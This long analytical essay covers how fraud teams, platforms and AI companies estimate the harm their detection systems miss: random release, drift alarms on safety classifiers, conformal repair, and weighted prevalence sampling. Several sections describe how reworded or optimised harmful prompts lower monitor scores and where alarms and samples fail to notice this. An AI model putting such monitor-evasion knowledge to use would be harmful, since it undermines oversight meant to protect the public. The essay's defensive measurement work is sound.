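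The company therefore has two kinds of labels. Investigators' labels are recent but cover only cards that the model already suspected. The other labels cover nearly everything, but they are old, and any fraud that neither the model nor the cardholder noticed is labeled a genuine transaction.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared models trained on these labels, using more than 75 million real online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the remaining labels arrived after a week. These are the results for the larger of their two datasets, from 2014 and 2015.

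| Training data | Fraudulent cards found per 100 checked | AUROC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, in separate models whose scores are averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |

The model trained only on investigators' labels found more fraudulent cards than the one with a week of perfect labels, yet it was by far the worst at ranking payments overall. A company that looked only at its alerts would think highly of this model. That judgment may be reasonable if investigators' time is the main constraint, but success among alerts is poor evidence about the payments that nobody checked. Similarly, if a monitor's flags usually turn out to be correct, that is poor evidence about the activity it didn't flag.

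The share of alerts that correctly flag fraud also rises and falls with the amount of fraud. All the models did best in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and poorly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. The company can correct for this only later, because it doesn't know how many cards were fraudulent until the disputes come in.

To correct for the investigators' biased sample, the researchers tried a standard statistical method that gives more weight to the kinds of payments investigators rarely see. This reduced the number of fraudulent cards found from 32 to 26. The payments most likely to be fraud were also the ones investigators were most likely to see, so the correction gave the least weight to the most useful examples. The correction did work when they replaced the investigators' sample with a random one of payments above €500.

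Money laundering can take much longer to surface than card fraud. According to Bolton and Hand, it can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a scheme. A 1970 law required American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and launderers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. Bolton and Hand say this kind of adaptation can lead to the pessimistic view that "only the incompetent money launderers are detected." Banks filed more than 10 million reports in 1994, but that total couldn't measure how much laundering took place below the threshold.

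### Payments that never happened

Disputes can reveal fraud only in payments that went through, so the company never finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, and the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

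*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the usual corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. Weighting lets one observed case stand for many similar ones, so it can't supply outcomes for a kind of case that the company always blocks. The paper proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using decisions on which experts consistently agree. This helps if the agreement comes from expertise, but experts can also agree on a mistake.

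When outcomes are missing from a model's training data, the resulting drop in performance can look like the work of opponents who have adapted. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payment company Stripe retrained its fraud model after a year, using the same method and the same amount of data. The new model did much worse, first in testing and then in use. The old model had been blocking payments, so the new one had to learn from data that lacked many of the clearest frauds. Manapat accepts that fraudsters change their behaviour, but says that this didn't cause such a dramatic drop.

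### Letting some payments through

Stripe's remedy was to let through a random share of the payments it would normally block. Manapat explains the calculation with a made-up example. The model gives each of a million payments a score from 0 to 100, and the company allows every payment that scores below 50 and a random 5% of those that score above it.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
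| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among allowed payments | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each allowed payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraud | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The company released one in 20 payments, so each released payment stands for 20, and the 4,000 frauds among the 5,000 released stand for 80,000. The model's recall is therefore 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%, and its precision is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. Without the released payments, the company would know about the 10,000 frauds it missed but couldn't tell whether it had stopped 80,000 more or 8,000.

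The same method can separate adaptation from deterrence. Suppose half as many payments score above 50 next month and the share of fraud among them stays the same, so the estimate for that group falls to 40,000. If disputes still reveal 10,000 frauds below 50, total fraud has dropped from 90,000 to 50,000. If they reveal 50,000, total fraud hasn't changed and recall has fallen to 44%. The number of blocked payments is the same in both cases.

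Stripe later refined the method by releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and almost none with very high scores. Each released payment gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release. This saves money but can make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100, each released payment counts as 10,000. Stripe's estimates covered the past 90 days, and they jumped whenever a payment with a very high weight entered or left that period.

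The method also requires independent cases, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to release or block all the attempts in a session together.

Other companies run similar experiments. Adyen, another payment company, randomly selects a very small share of transactions as "control traffic" and settles them regardless of their risk score. If a payment that the rules would have blocked is later disputed, the dispute confirms that blocking it would have been right. Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) describes tests in which the food delivery company exempted one group of users from a rule requiring an extra identity check and kept it for another. Comparing the groups shows what a single rule achieves, which counting the payments it stops can't do.

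The payments Stripe releases at random show how well its model handles today's traffic, but not how much fraud would arrive if the company turned the model off. Manapat presents random release as a way to estimate what payments would look like with no blocking at all, which is too optimistic if fraudsters respond to the system. Thieves who stay away because Stripe blocks fraud never submit a payment for it to release, and those who remain may already have changed their methods.

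Still, the method lets the company estimate how many good customers it turns away, which it can't do from disputes. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, that is about 1,000 fraudulent payments and 1,000 wrongly blocked ones. So even if the system stopped every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

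Some fraud is hard to label even when the payment goes through. In card testing, criminals make tiny purchases to find out which stolen cards work. PyData Amsterdam's *Gotta catch 'em all* (2025), the description of a conference talk, reports millions of attempts a month and calls them extremely difficult to detect without confirmed labels. Cardholders may well overlook a charge of a dollar or two. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* reports Stripe's statement that machine learning cut card testing by 80% in two years, while its yearly payment volume roughly doubled. That could be a real success, but the figure's accuracy depends on how well Stripe recognises the attacks that remain.

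### When nobody complains

Cardholders report fraud because they lose money. On social media, the people who post harmful material and those who look for it may both want it there, so neither group has a reason to report it. Instagram faced this problem when it banned searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users responded to restrictions on tags by misspelling them, and that the misspellings became more complex over time. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million posts and found that unusual spellings became more frequent. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent.

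The restrictions don't seem to have reduced people's opportunities to engage with the material. According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's announcement of the first study, the new tags gave people more content to view and engage with. Posts under those tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community did.

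The announcement's full title adds that banning words "makes it worse", but this comparison can't establish that. The people most committed to the community may have been the most willing to learn the new spellings, so their posts would have been more extreme even without a ban. To measure the ban's effect, researchers would need a similar community that Instagram left alone. Still, the study is strong evidence that a count of posts under the original tags would have missed a large and active group.

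Adding the misspellings to the count would have helped only for a while. Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who had stopped attaching hashtags or other textual clues to this material. Any count based on tags, whether made by the platform or a researcher, would miss those posts.

### What AI companies can borrow

AI companies face the same kind of adaptation, but they have much less help in finding what they missed.

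| Field | Who notices a missed case | Usual delay | What the company may never learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | The recipient | Until they read their mail | Which blocked messages were legitimate |
| Card fraud | The cardholder | Days to months | Which blocked payments were legitimate |
| Money laundering | Investigators | Often years | How much laundering nobody investigated |
| Restricted tags | People who know the new tags | Varies | How many posts carry no recognisable tag |
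| AI misuse | Often nobody | Unknown | Which answers people used to cause harm |

An AI company can't treat the absence of complaints as evidence that a conversation was harmless, although a card company can treat a charge as legitimate if nobody disputes it within a month. If a model helps someone plan a poisoning, the user won't complain, the victim may not know that AI was involved, and the police may never connect the crime to a conversation. In this respect, AI misuse is closer to money laundering, which also rarely prompts a complaint from a victim, than to card fraud.

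A card company eventually hears about much of the fraud it allowed, but it doesn't find out whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent. An AI company can judge a blocked request by reading it, without giving the user an answer, but it has more trouble finding the harmful requests it answered without noticing. Releasing a random sample of blocked requests wouldn't help find those, because they were never blocked.

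A cardholder who disputes a payment usually knows whether they made it, but a reviewer reading a question about a toxin often can't tell whether it came from a pharmacist or from someone planning to poison a person. Labels for AI misuse will therefore contain more guesses than fraud labels, even if reviewers see every request.

Releasing dangerous answers at random would also be indefensible. Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses, which a company can do because it knows the value of each payment. The harm from instructions for a biological weapon has no such limit, and it would fall on people outside the company. Random release would also help persistent users. If each blocked request had an independent 5% chance of release, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A company could release answers to a random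 share of blocked low-risk requests, such as routine medical questions blocked by mistake, to see whether users find them helpful.

The weighting method carries over more easily, because a company can choose conversations at random for review instead of for release. It can review a larger share of the conversations a monitor flags and a smaller share of the rest, then weight each by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimates can still be unstable, as Stripe's were. If reviewers read one in 10,000 unflagged conversations, each harmful one they find counts as 10,000, so finding one more or one fewer can change the estimate sharply.

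## Can a monitor's own scores reveal that users have adapted?

A monitor already scores every request, so a company could look for adaptation in those scores without having reviewers spend time labelling conversations. If many users reword harmful requests in milder language, some scores should fall, because monitors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. This works for large, sudden changes, but when harmful requests are rare, rewording shifts the overall distribution of scores so little that ordinary changes in harmless traffic can hide it.

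### How a drift alarm works

A drift alarm compares recent scores with scores from an earlier period. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that works in four steps:

1. Save a reference window of scores from a period when the monitor worked as intended.
2. Keep a current window of the latest scores, dropping the oldest whenever a new request arrives.
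3. Measure the distance between the two sets of scores.
4. Sound the alarm if the distance passes a threshold.

The distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Pick any score, such as 0.2, and find the share of requests at or below it in each window. If that share is 90% in the reference window and 70% in the current one, the gap at 0.2 is 0.20. The KS statistic is the largest gap at any score:

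D = the maximum over x of |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x.

Two samples of unchanged traffic differ a little by chance, so the threshold has to allow for that. Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, noted the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 numbers. This threshold is rough because it depends almost entirely on the two highest numbers.

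### The alarm in tests

Leong tried the alarm on four classifiers: DeBERTa, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, real jailbreaks, or harmful prompts with a string of characters that a program had optimised to fool a classifier. The 800 runs used windows of 100 or 200 scores.

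The alarm fired in every run, but only 86.8% of runs counted as successes, because in the rest it fired too early or also fired on a matching stream that never changed. With the smaller window, the alarm fired an average of about 40 requests after the change. False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged 500-request streams, depending on the classifier, which is roughly 40 to 190 false alarms per million requests. The true rates could be higher, because the prompts used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to test them.

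Detecting rewording would be much harder than detecting the change in this test. The test streams went from no harmful prompts to mostly harmful ones, which pushes scores up, whereas rewording lowers the scores of harmful requests that were already arriving. Leong accepts that the test measures how well the alarm detects an artificial change in scores and doesn't measure a loss of accuracy.

An alarm reveals little about harm, as an accident in the experiment showed. The software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 long texts. The alarm still succeeded in 78% to 95% of runs with these texts, depending on the classifier, because the filler scored differently from the earlier prompts.

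Smaller changes were harder to detect. In a simulation that mixed harmful prompts into harmless traffic, the KS alarm detected the change four times in five only once harmful prompts made up about 20% of requests. CUSUM and EWMA, which accumulate evidence from many small deviations, reached the same detection rate at only 4%. However, they took over 900 requests, and the simulation started them at the exact moment of the change.

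Varied harmless traffic was also a problem for the KS alarm. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold on the new mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. For long deployments, Leong recommends a reference window that moves forward with the traffic. This reduces false alarms from harmless drift, but if users adapt slowly, their softer requests also become part of the reference.

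### How much traffic the alarm needs

In the earlier example, harmful requests made up 1% of the company's traffic, and users changed 60% of them from blunt to indirect wording between January and February. Only 0.6% of all requests changed, so the share of scores below any given value can move by at most 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. It would move that much only if every reworded request dropped past the same score.

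For two windows of n requests each, the usual approximation treats a KS distance as significant at the 5% level if

D > 1.358 × √(2/n)

With D = 0.006, n has to be at least 2 × (1.358/0.006)², or about 100,000.

| Harmful share of traffic | Largest possible distance | Requests needed in each window |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0006 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 0.00006 | 1 billion |

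With every tenfold drop in prevalence, detecting adaptation requires a hundred times as much traffic. In one of Leong's tests with 100-score windows, the threshold was 0.292, nearly 50 times the largest distance that rewording could cause here.

The window sizes in the table are also optimistic, because at exactly those sizes the alarm could miss the change about half the time. To catch it nine times in ten, the company in the example would need about 220,000 requests per window. The 5% level applies to a single comparison, so a company that ran one every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

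The KS test needs so much data partly because it tests for any difference. A company could instead test only for a change in the flag rate. In the example, Llama Guard 3's flag rate fell from 1.85% to 1.38%, and about 5,400 requests from each month would be enough to make that drop statistically significant. For gpt-oss-safeguard, whose flag rate barely moved, it would take about 120,000 from each month. But this test can only confirm that the flag rate fell. Like a KS alarm, it can't show whether misusers reworded their requests or left, or therefore whether harm rose.

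More traffic doesn't solve that problem either. If exams end and 6,000 of every million requests change from biology questions to holiday plans, the scores can move as far as they did when misusers reworded their requests, and in the same direction. When only 0.01% of traffic is harmful, a change in 60 harmless requests per million is enough to have this effect. The largest services may well receive enough traffic to use windows of a billion requests, but their harmless traffic won't stay that constant. The alarm would probably fire in almost every window, usually for harmless reasons.

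### When a request fools the monitor

New misuse may not change a monitor's scores if it looks harmless to the monitor from the start. Leong tested this with 22 harmful prompts that a program had optimised until DeBERTa scored them as safe. An alarm on DeBERTa's own scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 still gave most of them high scores, but an alarm on its scores fired in only 14 of 40 runs, probably because 22 prompts are too few to change a window of 100 or 200 much.

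Comparing two classifiers on each request worked better. Of 49 optimised prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, 37 produced an unusually large disagreement with Llama Guard 3 and 46 with Text-Moderation. However, the program had optimised the prompts against DeBERTa alone. Softer wording lowered the flag rates of all four monitors in Karne's experiment, so two monitors may both rate a softened request as harmless.

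Leong also had a language model reword 30 harmful prompts, with 20 attempts at each, using DeBERTa's score as feedback. Only one prompt got past DeBERTa. DeBERTa did far better than Karne's monitors, which is some evidence that a monitor can resist rewording. But it rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts in a supposedly harmless collection as unsafe, so part of its resistance may come from flagging too many prompts.

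### Repairing the monitor without new labels

After an alarm, a company could try to judge how far it can still trust its monitor by using conformal prediction. This method gives each request a set of possible labels ("harmful", "harmless" or both) instead of a single verdict. It uses labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be to contain the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The share of sets that do is called coverage. The chosen coverage is guaranteed only if new requests resemble the labelled examples, so the guarantee fails when the traffic changes.

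Leong tried to restore coverage by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. With paraphrased harmful prompts, this worked for only one of the four classifiers.

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After it | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

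To calculate the weights, the method trains a small model to distinguish old requests from new ones, using the classifier's internal representation of each request. For the last three classifiers, that model separated old from new perfectly, so every old example was scored as unlike the new traffic and given the same minimum weight. This is almost the same as not reweighting, and the system gave no warning that the method had failed.

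In a test with real jailbreaks, compressing the representations to 32 numbers before calculating the weights raised Llama Guard 3's coverage from 56% to 89% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 90%. But the old labelled examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so these figures don't isolate the effect of wording. Reweighting also can't add softly worded harmful requests if the labelled examples include none, however good the weights are.

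### Adding a few human labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of human labels with many labels from an AI model. Suppose an AI grader checks a monitor's verdicts on 1,500 conversations and counts 4% as wrong. On another 100 conversations, the grader counts 5% as wrong and human reviewers count 9%. The grader appears to miss four percentage points of error, so the corrected estimate is

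4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%

The human labels correct the grader's bias, and the grader's many extra labels can make the estimate more precise. The method repeats this calculation as traffic arrives and averages all the results since monitoring began. It raises an alarm once there is strong statistical evidence that the average error has risen by more than a tolerance the company chose.

The guarantee keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level set in advance, which was 25% in most of the experiments, however long the monitoring runs. This holds even if the AI grader is poor, though a poor grader can delay a warranted alarm. Nothing guarantees that the method will detect a real rise in errors, or do so within any given time.

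Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small question-answering model, with one human-labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the method raised the alarm at about step 450.

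Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose a monitor misjudges 5% of requests for 300 days and 25% after that, and the company tolerates a rise of five percentage points, to 10%. The average error rate since the start takes another 100 days to reach that limit. The company could restart the average regularly, but each restart discards evidence.

Rare misuse is also a problem because the overall error rate mostly reflects harmless requests. In the January and February example, Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 86% to 39%, but its error rate across all requests rose only from 1.13% to 1.60%. If the monitor tolerated a rise of one percentage point, the company would have no reason to expect an alarm.

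The method allows traffic to change in any way over time, so rewording doesn't automatically break the guarantee. But at every step, the labelled and unlabelled conversations must be independent random draws from the same current traffic, and the human labels must be correct. If reviewers label only flagged conversations, they will mostly see blunt requests. The grader may do well on those and badly on softened ones, which would make the correction too small. Retries by one user aren't independent, and reviewers can miss a harmful aim that a request only implies.

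### A guarantee for requests chosen in advance

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to keep adjusting a conformal monitor. For each request, the system either produces a set of possible labels or asks a human for the correct one. It asks at random and gets no feedback on the sets it produces. Each human label shows how every available setting would have done on that request, and the system is adjusted towards settings that keep the correct label in the set without making the set too large.

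The method guarantees a minimum for average coverage:

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

The company chooses β, which works roughly as a coverage target. M is the number of settings available and T the number of requests.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on 8,584 plain prompts and 6,404 adversarial rewrites, some harmful and some safe. The underlying classifier was trained only on plain prompts and chose among 14 labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. Its accuracy fell from 0.785 on the plain prompts to 0.591 on the rewrites. Choosing the wrong type of risk also counts as an error, so this drop is not the same as a drop in recall.

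With β = 0.75 and 64 settings, the formula guarantees about 48% coverage on the rewrites. Measured coverage was 72%, and the average set contained three of the 14 labels. The system queried labels for about 5% of prompts. Over a million requests, guaranteed coverage would be within about five percentage points of β, and about 1% of requests, or 10,000 conversations, would need labels.

Even then, the guarantee covers all requests together, so when harmful requests are rare, a system could meet it and still miss every one of them. The same is true of Zhu and Han's guardrail.

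The proof also assumes that someone fixed the whole sequence of requests in advance. That person may know the classifier and the algorithm in full and choose the hardest possible prompts, but can't respond to what the system does. The proof therefore doesn't cover a user who rewords a request after a refusal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their adversarial prompts came from an existing dataset, so the test covered difficult wording but not users who adapt. The random labels would still be useful, because users can't know in advance which of their requests a person will label.

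## Does reviewing a random sample of conversations give a reliable rate?

A company can estimate how common harmful use is by picking conversations at random and having people or an AI model label them, instead of relying on its monitor's flags. Rewording a request to avoid a flag doesn't make the conversation less likely to be picked. Social media platforms have published rates based on such samples since 2018. The method works well for fairly common violations, but for rare ones a company may have to label more conversations than it can afford. The result always depends on whether reviewers recognise harm when they read it.

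### Measuring what enforcement misses

Facebook calls its rate "prevalence". *How Do We Measure Our Efforts to Keep Bad Content off Facebook?* (Schultz) defined it as the share of content views that go to content that breaks the rules. The company samples views, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once. Reviewers then label the sample. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020) gave the first figure for hate speech, which was 0.10% of views between July and September 2020.

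Removal statistics can't provide this rate. When Facebook began publishing figures on hate speech, its software had found 23.6% of the removed posts before anyone reported them, and by 2021 the share was over 97%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this percentage doesn't show what the company is missing. A platform could reach 100% by removing only what its software finds. A random sample can include posts that nobody has detected or reported.

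YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put it at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. The announcement also says that automated flagging detects 94% of all violative content. That probably means 94% of the videos YouTube removed, since nobody has a list of the violative videos it missed.

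If users learn to get past a filter, removals fall, but the posts stay up and reviewers find them in the sample, so prevalence rises. Something similar happened in early 2025, after Facebook's parent company, Meta, relaxed its moderation. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta took down less content overall, while violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistaken removals.

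Facebook's prevalence figure measures how much harmful content people see after enforcement. For an AI system, the equivalent is closer to the rate of harmful answers that safeguards miss than to the share of traffic that is harmful. A better filter lowers the figure even if people post just as much harmful material. An AI company therefore needs two samples, one of all requests, including blocked ones, and one of the answers users received. Facebook's figure also can't be put directly into the recall formula from Wei and colleagues, which multiplies prevalence by the number of posts, because Facebook counts views. Wei and colleagues describe the figure as a share of posts.

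### YouTube's method under review

Google, which owns YouTube, paid the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to review the Violative View Rate. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) explains that a classifier scores each video for risk and YouTube sorts views into five groups by score. YouTube then takes a random sample from each group and has people review the videos. Barnett illustrates this with invented traffic and 4,000 reviews a day. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

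| Group | Share of views | Views that break the rules | Views reviewed | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

Reviewers find about 24 violations a day this way, compared with eight in a plain random sample of the same size. To get the overall rate, YouTube weights each group's rate by its share of views. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of the daily estimate is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for the plain sample. That is still large relative to a rate of 0.2%, but averaging the daily estimates over three months reduces the 95% margin of error to about 0.01 points.

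Barnett called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but reviewed only the sampling. Barnett did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions, and had no access to the underlying data. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says that the published confidence intervals don't account for reviewer quality. Barnett's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, but the review's table gives 0.18%.

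YouTube changes the sample sizes every day, using the rates it found in each group over the previous 90 days. If violations shift to low-scoring videos, a larger share of the reviews goes to those videos. Barnett suggests that a 30-day window might be better when rates are changing quickly.

### Sampling suspicious content more often

Pinterest, where people share images and videos, goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had run daily for over a year:

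1. Give each item shown that day a weight that rises with its number of views and its score from a safety model.
2. Draw a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
3. Have a language model label each sampled item against the written policy.
4. Divide each item's contribution by its chance of selection.

The estimate is

prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

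The sums run over the sampled items. C is an item's number of views, Y is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and p is its chance of being picked in each draw. Dividing by p corrects for picking suspicious items more often, as it did for the payments that Stripe released. The safety model's score affects only how likely an item is to be reviewed, so if the model gets worse, the estimate stays right on average but becomes less precise.

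In three policy areas, the sample contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as it would have if Pinterest had weighted items by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest could typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. That precision requires several hundred violations in each daily sample, so these violations must be much easier to find than the rarest kinds of AI misuse. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

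Dobi and colleagues also tested the method in a simulation where violating items had an average score of 0.8 and harmless ones 0.2. The method works best when scores separate the two groups this well, and the simulation didn't include users trying to lower their scores.

### When users move out of the high-score group

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 messages a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor gives 20,000 messages a high score. Reviewers correctly label 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 980,000. Each harmful message they find in the high-score group counts as 20,000 / 5,000 = 4, and each one in the low-score group counts as 980,000 / 5,000 = 196.

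At first, 80 of the harmful messages have high scores and 20 have low ones. After users reword their requests, 20 have high scores and 80 have low ones.

| | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| High-score cases found, on average | 20 | 5 |
| Low-score cases found, on average | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Average estimate | 20 × 4 + 0.10 × 196 = 100 | 5 × 4 + 0.41 × 196 = 100 |
| Months with no low-score case | 90% | 66% |
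| Typical estimate in those months | 80 | 20 |
| Standard error | 64 | 125 |

The estimator is unbiased, averaging 100 both before and after the rewording, but the company sees only individual monthly estimates. Before the rewording, the estimate is usually about 80. Afterwards, it is about 20 in two months out of three, which looks like a drop of three-quarters. In most of the remaining months, reviewers find a single low-score case and the estimate jumps to about 216, which a manager could easily dismiss as a fluke.

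A plain random sample of 10,000 messages would have a standard error of about 100 in both periods. Weighting by the monitor's score therefore gives a better estimate than plain sampling while the monitor works, but a worse one once users have learned to get low scores.

YouTube's daily adjustment might not help here. In Barnett's example, reviewers find about 94 violations in the lowest-risk group over 90 days, which is enough to notice a change. But the AI company's reviewers find only one low-score case about every two and a half months. After a few months without any, the company might decide that the low-score group is safe and move reviewers away from it.

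A year of pooled samples would almost certainly include at least one low-score case, and about five on average, but users may have adapted again by then. Facebook's researchers treat 30 days as the longest period they can pool without hiding major changes. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a platform report the upper end of the plausible range when a violation is this rare. The paper's method groups items by score and starts from a weak assumption that each group contains some violations, so the estimate stays above zero even when the sample contains none.

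For the two groups in the example, the method gives an upper bound of about 450 harmful messages in a typical month before the rewording and about 390 in a month afterwards with no low-score case. The company would see that its data are compatible with no improvement, but also with a large real improvement that it couldn't confirm.

Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate margins of error by repeatedly resampling the labelled data, fails when the labels include no violations in a group, because the resamples won't include any either. In simulations that used real scores from a social network, Torabi and colleagues found that bootstrapping with 20,000 labels or fewer badly underestimated the upper bound for a violation with a prevalence of 0.03%. Their own method was reliable for this violation with more than 20,000 labels, but it needed 50,000 for a more common violation, at 0.26%, because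 the chance of that violation varied more with the score.

### How many labels a rare harm needs

If a share p of conversations is harmful, a random sample of n conversations contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, n must be about 3/p. Detecting a change takes a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the harmful share has halved from p, a company needs about 47/p labeled conversations in each period.

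| Prevalence | Labels for a 95% chance of one case | Labels per period to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 47 million |

These figures assume plain random sampling, independent conversations and perfect labels. By the same rule, if reviewers find nothing harmful in 30,000 conversations, prevalence could still be as high as about one in 10,000. At a service with a billion conversations a month, that would be about 100,000 harmful ones.

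According to Torabi and colleagues, a platform could get roughly 1,000 human labels a day for each policy, or 30,000 a month. Pinterest's language model processes over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. A large company can therefore now get enough labels for the bottom row of the table.

For the most severe harms, a company can have a model check all traffic instead of a sample. Anthropic did this after a setting meant only for internal use switched off its biological weapons filters and the logging of flagged traffic for 133 million contractor chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get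 harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A random sample would have needed to cover nearly 5% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 62 cases. A full search has no sampling error, but it finds only the cases that the model recognises.

### When the labels are wrong

When harm is rare, a labeller's false alarms distort this estimate just as a monitor's false alarms distort the flag rate. Weighting makes the problem worse in a small sample. In the example with 1,000,000 messages, one false alarm in the low-score group adds 196 to the estimate, nearly twice the true total.

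Missed cases are harder to notice. If softer wording gets past the labeller as well as the monitor, as it got past several of Karne's monitors at once, the measured rate can fall when the true rate hasn't, however large the sample is. Suppose the labeller recognises 90% of harmful messages with high scores but only 40% of those with low scores. Even if it read all the traffic, it would find 80 of the 100 harmful messages before the rewording and 50 afterwards. Human reviewers can have the same weakness, particularly if a company trains them on examples that its monitor found.

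Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's accuracy was within about 3.2% (relative) of human reviewers' accuracy on examples that policy experts had checked. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to people for review. These checks can catch a labeller drifting from human judgement, but they wouldn't reveal a kind of violation that is missing from the test examples and that the human reviewers also overlook. For many policies, unclear cases and changes in topic caused more of the daily variation than sampling did, and Dobi and colleagues warn that extra labels alone don't help when the labelling decisions are poor.

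Meta's figures show that a change in labelling can move a published rate. The rate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an earlier apparent rise in the same category to improved measurement, with "no actual increase in views".

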